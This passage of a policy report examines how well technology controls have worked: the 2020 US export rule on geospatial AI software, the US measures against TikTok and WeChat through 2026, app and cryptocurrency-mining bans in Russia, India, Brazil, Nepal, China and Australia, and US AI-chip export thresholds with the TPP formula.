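Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, while the hacking rule was still pending. Section 1758 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. Several departments would do this together, using public and classified information, according to *Commerce Requests Comments on Emerging Technology Controls* (2018), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine.

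On 19 November 2018 BIS published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for ideas that comes before a draft rule. It listed 14 broad categories of technology, including AI and machine learning, for which its examples included computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing. The public had 30 days to comment (Gibson Dunn, 2018). The categories largely matched those in a Pentagon unit's report on China from earlier that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018). Listing a technology for export control might also oblige foreign investors to declare stakes in companies that worked on it.

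The main AI control that followed was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which took effect on 6 January 2020 and required a licence for every country but Canada. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to recognising images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. The software also had to meet all four of these conditions:

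1. It has a graphical interface in which a user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
2. It adjusts the scale, colour and rotation of those examples to make them more alike.
3. It trains the network on the marked examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

A program that learned from already labelled images and had no interface for labelling them fell outside the control, as did almost everything else in computer vision. BIS did not expect a material increase in licence applications.

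The control was also temporary. BIS put the software in a holding category, created in 2012, where items stay for one year. BIS can extend a listing only if the government has proposed the control to a multilateral body. When it extended this control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) noted that the United States had submitted a proposal to Wassenaar. But the pandemic prevented the members' annual meeting in 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). BIS renewed the control again in January 2022, and Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that the agency was preparing to make it permanent.

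It is debatable whether this control resulted from the 2018 Act. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) notes that BIS used the older holding category and was still studying emerging AI technologies. Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) nevertheless called the software an "emerging technology". On the law firm's stricter reading, the new procedure had produced no AI control by the time the satellite rule appeared.

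Little followed from the notice, partly because BIS had only asked which technologies deserved control. Treating the whole AI category as the announced scope greatly overstates the narrowing. Definitions were another obstacle, because exporters must be able to tell whether a product is covered, and "computer vision" describes both missile guidance and a phone's camera. The failure of a broad definition of software in 2015 may have made BIS cautious, though there is no direct evidence of that. AI researchers also publish much of their work, which puts it beyond the reach of export law. A lasting control on the satellite software was meant to depend on agreement among the Wassenaar members, who decide by consensus and did not meet in the year the proposal was due.

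### Repair or retreat

The hacking rule can be read as the repair of a bad draft. BIS asked for comments that it had no duty to seek and admitted that it did not know what effects the rule would have. The critics, who included civil liberties groups with no commercial interest, identified a real defect, since hardly anyone wanted a licence requirement for telling a software maker about a flaw in its own product. The test of intended use still restricts the 2013 entry's original target, because a penetration tester working for a network's owner can use ACE but a spyware vendor whose customers break into phones without their owners' permission cannot.

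On the other reading, BIS gave way to pressure. Companies that sold offensive security tools helped organise the opposition, and the United States responded by trying to delete the whole concept, when correcting the faulty definition would have been enough. Human rights groups had wanted the control, so the civil liberties lobby was split, unlike in the 1990s. BIS also gave up the presumption against zero-day exploits and rootkits, which it could have kept while exempting bug reports. It also made network monitoring systems eligible for ACE, although they had drawn far fewer comments than hacking tools.

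The 2017 changes are better explained as repairs to the 2013 entry than as a response to pressure, because they removed activities that the entry was not aimed at. Pressure seems to better explain some of BIS's 2021 concessions, especially on monitoring systems, though one rule cannot show how much comments sway agencies in general. The new test also has a weakness. Outside the countries of concern, the exception depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know about the buyer's plans, and a seller who wants the contract has little incentive to find out.

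The same comparison cannot be made for AI because BIS never published a draft of a broad AI control. There is no earlier text to use in judging whether the commenters improved a rule or persuaded the agency not to issue one.

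## US actions against TikTok and WeChat, 2020–2026

The American ban on TikTok, a short-video app from the Beijing company ByteDance, met obstacles at almost every stage. President Trump told reporters on 31 July 2020 that he was banning the app. Within a week he had added WeChat, a messaging and payments app from the Chinese company Tencent that many Chinese speakers in the United States use to reach relatives in China.

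### The 2020 orders and the Commerce list

On 6 August 2020, President Trump invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president block foreign transactions during a declared emergency, in the executive order *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok*. The order prohibited transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, starting 45 days later, and left the Commerce Department to define which transactions it covered. A companion order did the same for WeChat. India had banned both apps weeks earlier. In a letter to Congress, the White House argued that TikTok's data could let the Chinese Communist Party track federal employees and collect material for blackmail.

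Trump also wanted ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. In early August he said that an American company could buy it and that the Treasury should get a large share of the price. On 14 August he used a separate power, the review of foreign takeovers, to give ByteDance 90 days to sell.

Commerce published its list of prohibited transactions on 18 September, two days before the bans were due to start. The list barred app stores from carrying either app or its updates, and barred American companies from hosting the apps, speeding up their traffic or building their code into other software. It also barred payments through WeChat inside the United States. For TikTok, only the app store ban was due to start on 20 September, and the rest would follow on 12 November. Users faced no penalty, so the ban on "any transaction" covered only services that companies sell to the two owners. Commerce then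 delayed TikTok's app store ban by a week because Trump had approved in principle a plan for Oracle and Walmart to buy a stake.

Judges blocked all of it before any part took effect:

| Date (2020) | Court | What the judge blocked | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | San Francisco | All the WeChat prohibitions | Serious questions under the First Amendment |
| 27 September | Washington, DC | TikTok's removal from app stores | Exceptions in the 1977 law |
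| 30 October | Philadelphia | The TikTok measures due on 12 November | The exception for informational materials |
| 7 December | Washington, DC | All the TikTok prohibitions | The same exceptions, and Commerce's failure to consider alternatives |

The 1977 law does not let a president regulate, even indirectly, personal communications that carry nothing of value, or the import and export of informational materials such as films and photographs. Two judges found that TikTok's videos and messages fell under those exceptions. In the WeChat case, Judge Laurel Beeler relied on the Constitution. She reasoned that Chinese speakers had no real substitute for the app, that the government had little evidence that a ban would solve the security problem, and that it could have tried a narrower measure, such as keeping WeChat off official devices. None of the judges denied that China posed a security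 threat. Congress could get around the TikTok rulings by passing a law without those exceptions.

### Revocation and a slower rule

The Biden administration asked the courts in February 2021 to pause the cases over the TikTok and WeChat bans, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. On 9 June Biden revoked both bans and told the Commerce Department to judge apps from foreign adversaries by general criteria. The order to sell TikTok remained in force, and ByteDance continued negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

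Commerce took two years to write the criteria into its rules on technology supply chains. The final rule, published on 16 June 2023, covers "connected software applications", meaning programs for end-user devices that collect, process or transmit data over the internet. Officials weigh who owns or manages the app, whether a foreign adversary could use it for spying, how sensitive its data and users are, and whether independent auditors can check it. The rule lets Commerce review thousands of apps but does not itself prohibit any. Commerce first used its wider supply-chain powers to ban a product in June 2024, when it prohibited antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

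### The April 2024 law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law on 24 April 2024. The Act, set out in a note to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits app stores and hosting services from distributing, maintaining or updating a covered app in the United States. The ban on TikTok was to begin after 270 days, on 19 January 2025. A version that the House passed in March had allowed 180 days.

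Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the ban. Other apps, including WeChat, are covered only if a foreign adversary controls them, they have more than a million monthly users, and the President determines that they pose a significant threat, after a public notice and a report to Congress.

The fines apply to app stores and hosting firms, and the Attorney General may not pursue individual users. The maximum fine is $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of the violation.

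ByteDance could avoid the ban through a *qualified divestiture*, which requires the President to determine two things. The first is that no foreign adversary still controls the app. Control can mean a stake of 20% or more held from an adversary country, or being subject to a foreign owner's direction. The second is that the sale rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and any data-sharing agreement. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that binding agreements for such a sale were in place.

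TikTok sued and lost in a federal appeals court in Washington. It then asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction. The Court treated the request as a full appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, and heard argument nine days before the deadline.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in an unsigned opinion without dissents. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but considered the law content neutral because, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney summarised the reasoning, Congress had singled out TikTok over a foreign adversary's control. They therefore applied *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than it needs to. They found that the law met this test as a way to keep China from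 collecting the personal data of 170 million Americans. The government had also argued that China could manipulate what Americans watched, but the justices did not rely on this because they thought Congress would have passed the law to protect the data alone.

### Fourteen hours, then a year of suspensions

TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of 18 January, hours before the law took effect, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Trump, who would take office on the 20th, promised not to enforce the law. TikTok was running again about 14 hours after it had gone dark, as TechNode's *Apple to restore TikTok on US App Store after attorney general letter* (2025) reported. Trump then signed five orders telling the Justice Department to take no action:

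| Signed | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Together they covered just over a year, about four times the longest extension the law allowed, and Trump never made the certification required for an extension.

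A suspension order did not satisfy the companies, as letters in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) show. On 30 January the Acting Attorney General wrote to Apple, Google and others that they had committed no violation and incurred no liability. After Apple and Google wrote back, the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, replied on 11 February that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them. TikTok returned to both stores two days later, according to OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025).

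Other firms then obtained the same wording. The 5 April letter to Microsoft omitted it, but Bondi sent another that included it three days later. Some of the drafting was hasty, and the March letter to Digital Realty, a data centre company, gave up the government's claims against Amazon. The letters became public only in July 2025, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

Bondi argued that Congress could not have meant the law to infringe the President's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answered that a court may read a law narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only when its wording is ambiguous, and that this law, with its single 90-day extension, is clear. He also thought the promises would probably not bind a later administration.

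### What the promise was worth

The companies that relied on those letters risked fines of $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users, about nine times Apple's profit in its 2024 financial year. A single firm would probably not face the full amount, because its fine would count only the people who used the app as a result of its own violation. An app store that had sent updates to 50 million people could still be fined up to $250 billion. If its lawyers put the chance of paying that maximum at one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $250 million.

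The companies' legal risk lasts longer than the suspensions did. The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so an administration that took office in January 2029 would have at least a year to act on conduct from 2025. The later sale does not clearly remove this risk. The ban "shall cease to apply" once a qualified divestiture takes place, but the law does not cancel fines for the months before it. The companies would argue that they had relied on written assurances from the Attorney General, a defence that courts sometimes accept. They evidently thought a suit was unlikely, and may have cared as much about staying on good terms with the sitting administration as about the law.

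The government has collected no penalty under the 2024 law. In August 2026, TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims under an older law on children's online privacy (Viviani, 2026, *TikTok, ByteDance reach $400 million settlement with US Justice Dept*).

### The joint venture

Trump's order of 25 September 2025 declared a planned sale to be a qualified divestiture, and the resulting joint venture began operating on 22 January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* sets out the terms. Silver Lake (a private equity firm), Oracle and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment fund) each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Oracle stores Americans' data. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data, checks the source code and decides what to moderate. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance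 owns, keeps advertising, marketing and online shopping, and its chief executive sits on the venture's seven-member board.

ByteDance holds 19.9% of TikTok's US joint venture, just below the legal limit of 20%, and its stake is still the largest. Under the December 2025 agreement, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to hold another 30.1% (Ortutay, 2025, *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX*). Together the two holdings make up half the company, although the legal limit counts only owners from adversary countries. ByteDance also keeps the intellectual property in the algorithm, according to an internal memo (Lv, 2025, *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*).

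The algorithm is the weakest point in the deal's legal case. In *Letter to TikTok USDS*, Markey (2026) argued that licensing it from ByteDance is the continuing relationship that Congress had prohibited. The senator, who had opposed the 2024 law, doubted that reviewing the code would help much, because it runs to an estimated two billion lines and a Justice Department official had earlier estimated that a full review would take three years. If ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, the venture would have to either release it unreviewed or leave users exposed. Markey asked for a copy of the licence, which the parties had not published.

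A separate 2022 law had barred from government devices any version of TikTok from a company that ByteDance owned. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that "owned" meant a controlling stake and that the venture was independent. It based the second conclusion largely on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the reading in its headline as a claim that "owned" no longer means "owned". In August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) told agencies that their staff could use TikTok on government devices.

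A court may still rule on the sale. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026, later joined by a former ByteDance employee, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They argue that all five suspensions and the approval of the deal were illegal, and that Trump turned down a lawful bid worth $6 billion more. The government argues that they missed a 90-day deadline, which it counts from the September order, and that shareholders cannot sue over a fall in the value of their stock. In July the appeals court left those objections to the judges who will hear the case, which was still open in November.

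### A failed ban or a threat that worked

Trump asked for a sale within two weeks of the ban, and Congress included a sale as an option in the 2024 law. This is rare evidence of a bargaining motive from before the outcome was known. If the threat of a ban was a bargaining tactic, it worked, since ByteDance gave up majority ownership of its American business and control over Americans' data and content moderation after years of refusing to sell. Investors will also pay the US government about $10 billion, according to reports cited by VideoAge International, much as Trump had proposed in 2020.

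Critics can point out that the arrangement resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years ago, under which Oracle would store the data and inspect the code (Fortune, 2026). The 2024 law was supposed to force a complete break from ByteDance, which that plan did not include. Each suspension also showed ByteDance that it could miss a deadline without penalty, which weakened the threat of enforcement while the terms were under negotiation.

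TikTok's ownership changed, which probably would not have happened without the law. The law equally requires an operational break between TikTok's US business and ByteDance, but the terms made public so far do not provide one. Trump first announced a ban, but in practice users lost access to TikTok for about 14 hours and the app was missing from the main stores for 25 days.

WeChat's case was simpler because the US government did not ask Tencent to sell the app. A judge in San Francisco blocked the 2020 ban the day before it was due to start, and Biden revoked it nine months later. The 2024 law that named TikTok did not name WeChat.

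## Bans on apps and cryptocurrency mining in other countries, 2018–2026

The American ban on TikTok interrupted the service only briefly. Other governments have blocked apps for weeks or years, and China shut down most of its cryptocurrency mining. How well each ban worked depended partly on its *control point*, the party the government relied on to carry it out. For an app, this can be the network operators, the app stores, the company that runs the service, or the users.

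| Ban | Announced scope | Control point | Measured effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Telegram | The whole app | Network operators | Users at least doubled | April 2018 to June 2020 |
| India: Chinese apps | 59 apps, and over 200 by the end of 2020 | App stores, operators and the companies | TikTok lost about 200 million users almost at once | Since June 2020 |
| China: cryptocurrency mining | All mining | Power suppliers and local officials | Estimated share of Bitcoin mining fell from 44% to zero, then returned to 21% | Since mid-2021 |
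| Brazil: X | The whole service | Operators, with fines for users | Most users lost access and many joined rivals | 39 days in 2024 |
| Russia: WhatsApp and Telegram | Calls, then the apps | Operators | WhatsApp's monthly users down 30% in a year, Telegram's up 26% | Since August 2025 |
| Nepal: 26 platforms | Every large platform that had not registered | Operators | Too short to measure well | About four days in 2025 |
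| Australia: social media for under-16s | Children's accounts on the main platforms | The companies | Account holders aged 10 to 15 fell from 52% to 42% | Since December 2025 |

### Russia and Telegram

In April 2018 a Russian court ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security services keys to its users' private conversations. The media regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent network operators lists of IP addresses to block. Telegram moved to addresses rented from large cloud companies, whose services thousands of unrelated sites also used. Within days Roskomnadzor had blocked more than 18 million addresses and disrupted dozens of other services, but Telegram showed no sign of losing users, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia's Ban Amid Internet Chaos* (2018).

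The regulator's blacklist had shrunk to about 650,000 addresses by the time it lifted the Telegram ban in June 2020, according to Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics. Ridl puts Telegram's Russian users at 15 million when the ban began and 30 million when it ended, while Silicon UK's *Russia Unblocks Telegram After Two-Year Ban* gives a starting figure of 10 million. By either count the app grew quickly, though it might have done so without the ban. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) describes how users got round the block, for example by disguising their traffic. Government agencies and state media also kept using the app throughout the ban, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

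The number of addresses Roskomnadzor blocked reflected its effort, but was a poor guide to whether anyone had stopped using Telegram. Researchers can test a block directly with *network probes*, computers inside a country that request a site and record the response. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), a study of Europe's blocks on Russian outlets, combined RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices, with tests by volunteers for the OONI project, which warns them of the risks beforehand.

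Network tests can mislead about how widely a site is blocked and why. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested more than 59,000 Russian DNS resolvers, the servers that turn a site's name into an address, over two weeks in April 2024. It found no nationwide block on the AI sites it tested, but TransTeleCom, one of the largest operators, continuously blocked the site of Llama, Meta's AI model. A test on that network alone would have suggested a Russian ban on Llama. The operator may not have been targeting Llama, because the site pointed to a Facebook address and Russia had banned Facebook in 2022. DNS tests also miss operators that answer the lookup correctly and then slow or drop the traffic. Network tests cannot show how many people avoid a local block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere.

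Russia was better equipped for its second campaign because the state had by then installed its own filtering equipment in operators' networks, which can recognise an app by its traffic pattern as well as its address. Officials restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and by early 2026 they were blocking WhatsApp and slowing Telegram. They also promoted a state-backed messenger, Max, and the main mobile carriers agreed to waive data charges for it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

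Estimates disagree on whether Telegram's Russian audience grew or shrank under the restrictions. *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp* рвануло вверх* (CNews, 2026) cites the analytics firm Digital Budget's counts of Android users who opened each app at least once a month. Between September 2025 and September 2026, WhatsApp fell from 82 million to 57.9 million, while Telegram rose from 91 million to 114 million. *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) reported in June that both apps' audiences had nearly halved.

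A monthly count includes people who open an app once and give up because it barely works, so it can rise while daily use collapses. The total of 114 million is also doubtful. Even without iPhone owners, it would be more than three-quarters of Russia's population, which suggests that the firm counted some people more than once. Advertisers, who pay to reach actual readers, were still raising their Telegram budgets in June 2026, according to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026). Russia's competition authority had declared such advertising illegal but had not yet fined anyone for it.

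### India, Brazil and Nepal

On 29 June 2020, two weeks after Chinese and Indian troops fought a deadly battle on their border, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. Within about a day, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores, network operators blocked it, and the company cut off Indian users. The government made the order permanent in January 2021. When TikTok's website briefly opened for some Indians in August 2025, officials said they had not lifted the ban.

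India's TikTok ban was enforced almost as widely as announced because TikTok cooperated. It hoped to negotiate its return, whereas Telegram had spent money and effort evading Russia's block. TikTok's users also had an alternative, since Instagram launched its own short videos in India within days. A few banned products returned under new arrangements. The game PUBG Mobile, which India banned in September 2020, came back in 2021 under another name, published by its South Korean owner instead of the Chinese company Tencent.

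India's ban on TikTok was visible immediately in app store data, because downloads stopped. Download counts are less useful for estimating how many people the ban affected, because people replace their phones and try apps they do not keep. The analytics firm Sensor Tower had credited TikTok with more than 600 million downloads in India, about three times its number of users there.

On 30 August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court suspended X, formerly Twitter, which had refused to block certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. He also ordered Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps from their stores, but dropped that part within hours. The suspension remained, as did a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X.

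In mid-September X became available again to many Brazilians after it moved to addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of sites. Roskomnadzor had faced the same problem in 2018. In Brazil, Cloudflare helped the regulator separate X's traffic from that of other sites, and Moraes threatened X with a further fine of five million reais a day. X then met the court's conditions by naming a representative, blocking the accounts and paying its fines, and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

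Outside observers followed Brazil's suspension of X largely through traffic estimates, in which companies such as Cloudflare count the requests that cross their own networks and sort them by country. These estimates overstate a ban's effect because a Brazilian who connects through a VPN server in Miami is counted as being in the United States. Figures for rival apps offer a partial check. Bluesky, a similar network, reported more than two million new users within about a week, most of them from Brazil, but people could join Bluesky without leaving X.

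Nepal told its operators on 4 September 2025 to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, that had missed a deadline to register with the government. TikTok had registered and stayed online. On 8 September young people protested against the ban and corruption, and police killed 19 people. The government restored the platforms that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. One VPN company reported that sign-ups from Nepal had risen by several thousand per cent, but this is hard to interpret without the number of earlier sign-ups, which was probably tiny.

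### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the public record and earns new coins. The machines use a great deal of electricity, so the Chinese government could restrict mining through the power supply, which it could not do with apps. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on mining, and over the next few weeks provincial officials closed mining sites and told power companies to cut them off. The main national rules came only in September, when the planning agency banned new mining projects and ordered existing ones to be phased out.

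The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power:

| Month | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Miners do not report their locations, so the Cambridge researchers inferred them. Most miners join a *pool*, which combines their machines' work and divides the earnings, and the pool's servers receive each miner's IP address. A few pools gave Cambridge totals by country, and the researchers assumed that miners outside these pools had the same geographic distribution. These pools handled only a minority of the world's mining, and most had Chinese origins, which probably raised the estimate of China's share.

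The larger problem is that miners can hide behind foreign IP addresses, and Chinese miners had a strong reason to do so after June 2021. It is hard to believe that China's share of the world's mining power fell to exactly zero, or that it returned to a fifth in a single month. Cambridge's explanation was that many miners had kept working in secret through foreign servers and had later become less careful. The centre also attributed the surprisingly large shares of Germany and Ireland to rerouted connections rather than real machines.

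Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power without knowing where the machines are, using the public record of the puzzle's difficulty and the rate at which miners solve it. That total fell by 38% in June 2021, so a large part of China's machines did stop. Because this shrank the total, the American share rose even before miners added new machines in Texas.

Cambridge's monthly map of Bitcoin mining ends in January 2022. In October 2025 the mining-data site Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14%, the third largest in the world. If that is roughly right, the nominally total ban removed most of China's share and has kept it down for years, but a considerable industry remains.

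### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Politicians and reporters describe the law as a social media ban for under-16s, but it applies only to accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in. Neither children nor parents face penalties. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has concentrated on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

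By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by the start of March they had stopped about 310,000 more, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reported that Meta alone had barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by December 2026. eSafety warned that the number of accounts was not the number of users, because many children had several accounts, including dormant ones that the platforms also had to remove.

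Surveys show how far the two measures can differ. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety surveyed the same 803 children before the law and about three months after it, having already surveyed parents in January. Researchers at the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, published their own survey in The BMJ, a medical journal, and Boing Boing summarised it in *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. ProPakistani's *Over 60% Australian Teens Are Still Using Social Media Despite The Ban* (2026) reported a poll by the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) studied whether teenagers follow their friends.

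| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | Children with an account: 49.7% before, 31.3% after |
| eSafety, children | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | With an account: 52.4% before, 42.1% after. Using a platform: 85.9% before, 81.5% after |
| University of Newcastle | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | Over 85% of under-16s still used a restricted platform |
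| Molly Rose Foundation | 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 | 61% of earlier users still had an active account |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 746 teenagers | About one in four aged 14 to 15 complied |

Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer children with any account, compared with some five million accounts removed. The other removals mostly took away one of a child's several accounts, an account the child replaced, or one nobody was using.

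The shares of under-16s who kept their own accounts are a better test of the law as written than the most quoted figure, that 85% still use the platforms, because the law does not forbid use. Parents' answers probably make the law look more effective than it is, because in eSafety's second study the proportion of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Online polls have the opposite bias if they miss children who stopped using the platforms. The Newcastle sample is small once split by age. In that study, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and did not change among those aged 12 and 13, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*. It rose among older teenagers, whom the law does not cover, so a simple before-and-after comparison may understate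 the effect on 14- and 15-year-olds.

Half of the children who kept an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In its March review, the regulator also criticised platforms that invited children who had given their age as 14 to take a facial age check, which is least accurate near the threshold, and platforms that allowed ten or more attempts when the recommended maximum was five. Some platforms required a lawyer's letter before accepting a parent's report that a child was under age.

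Teenagers would think it worthwhile to comply only if about two-thirds of their peers did, according to BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary of research by Bursztyn and colleagues from the University of Chicago. The research also found that most banned teenagers believed their peers were still on the platforms. The eSafety survey gives slightly more reason to expect change, since the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%.

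Children could also have moved to apps that the regulator was not watching. Downloads of some smaller apps jumped around 10 December but soon fell, according to an eSafety (2026) briefing to the minister. Bluesky had 1,571 Australian downloads in the first week of December and 136 in the last two weeks. The children's survey did find that Pinterest use rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, a slower shift that figures for new downloads could easily miss.

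No platform had paid a penalty by late summer. The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026. On 19 August, MLex (2026) reported that it had yet to start a civil penalty case. A platform can have some under-age users without being in breach, so the regulator has to prove in court that the company's systems fell short of reasonable steps. In July it told a Senate inquiry that it was unlikely to succeed without the power to demand key documents, according to *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases* (Maguire, 2026).

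In June, the government had announced a plan to give the regulator that power and to raise the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). ABC News still reported the lower maximum in November, when the High Court heard challenges to the law from Reddit and a rights group (*Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

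## US chip export rules, 2022–2026

The app bans depended on a control point inside the country that imposed them, whereas US limits on China's access to AI chips depend on the companies that design and make the chips. Most of these companies are American or depend on American tools. Chips cannot be copied over the Internet as encryption software can, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with an advantage. Even so, it has rewritten its chip rules many times since October 2022, and some lasted only weeks or never bound anyone.

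In the table, "widening" means a change that brought more sales under the rules, "narrowing" means one that removed some sales from them, and "reversal" means that officials stopped applying an earlier measure altogether.

| Date | Step | Kind | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS limits sales of fast AI chips to China | Start | |
| 17 October 2023 | It adds chips that Nvidia had redesigned to escape the limits | Widening | 375 |
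| 2 December 2024 | It adds memory for AI chips and more chipmaking machines | Widening | 412 |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to the whole world | Widening | 42 |
| 9 April 2025 | A letter to Nvidia stops sales of its H20 chip to China | Widening | 86 |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department gives up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Reversal | 34 |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it will get licences for the H20 | Reversal | 62 |
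| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends its blacklists to firms that listed companies own | Widening | 77 |
| 10 November 2025 | It suspends that rule for a year | Reversal | 42 |
| 15 January 2026 | It starts to consider licences for the faster H200 | Narrowing | 66 |
| 9 November 2026 | It prolongs the suspension by two months | Reversal, prolonged | 298 |
| 19 November 2026 | It limits remote use of chips and adds five countries, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Widening, and a reversal made formal | 10 |

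### The 2022 thresholds and how to compute TPP

On 26 August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, an is-informed letter that required a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. In September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. BIS published a general rule on 7 October.

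The rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS would deny licences for China by default. The rule also applied to chips made abroad, because the Taiwanese factories that produce Nvidia's designs use American software and machines.

BIS later named the speed measure *total processing performance* (TPP). It counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

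TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The TPP formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The A100 performs 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, performs 74 trillion, for a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368.

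A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is based on its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so designers can't change it much by switching to shorter numbers. The H100 performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and its TPP is roughly 15,800 either way. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. Exporters must ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip.

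### Redesigned chips and the 2023 revision

A month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese buyers, an A100 with its connection to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was an H100 with that connection also slowed. Both chips fell outside the rule but kept the full computing speed that TPP measures.

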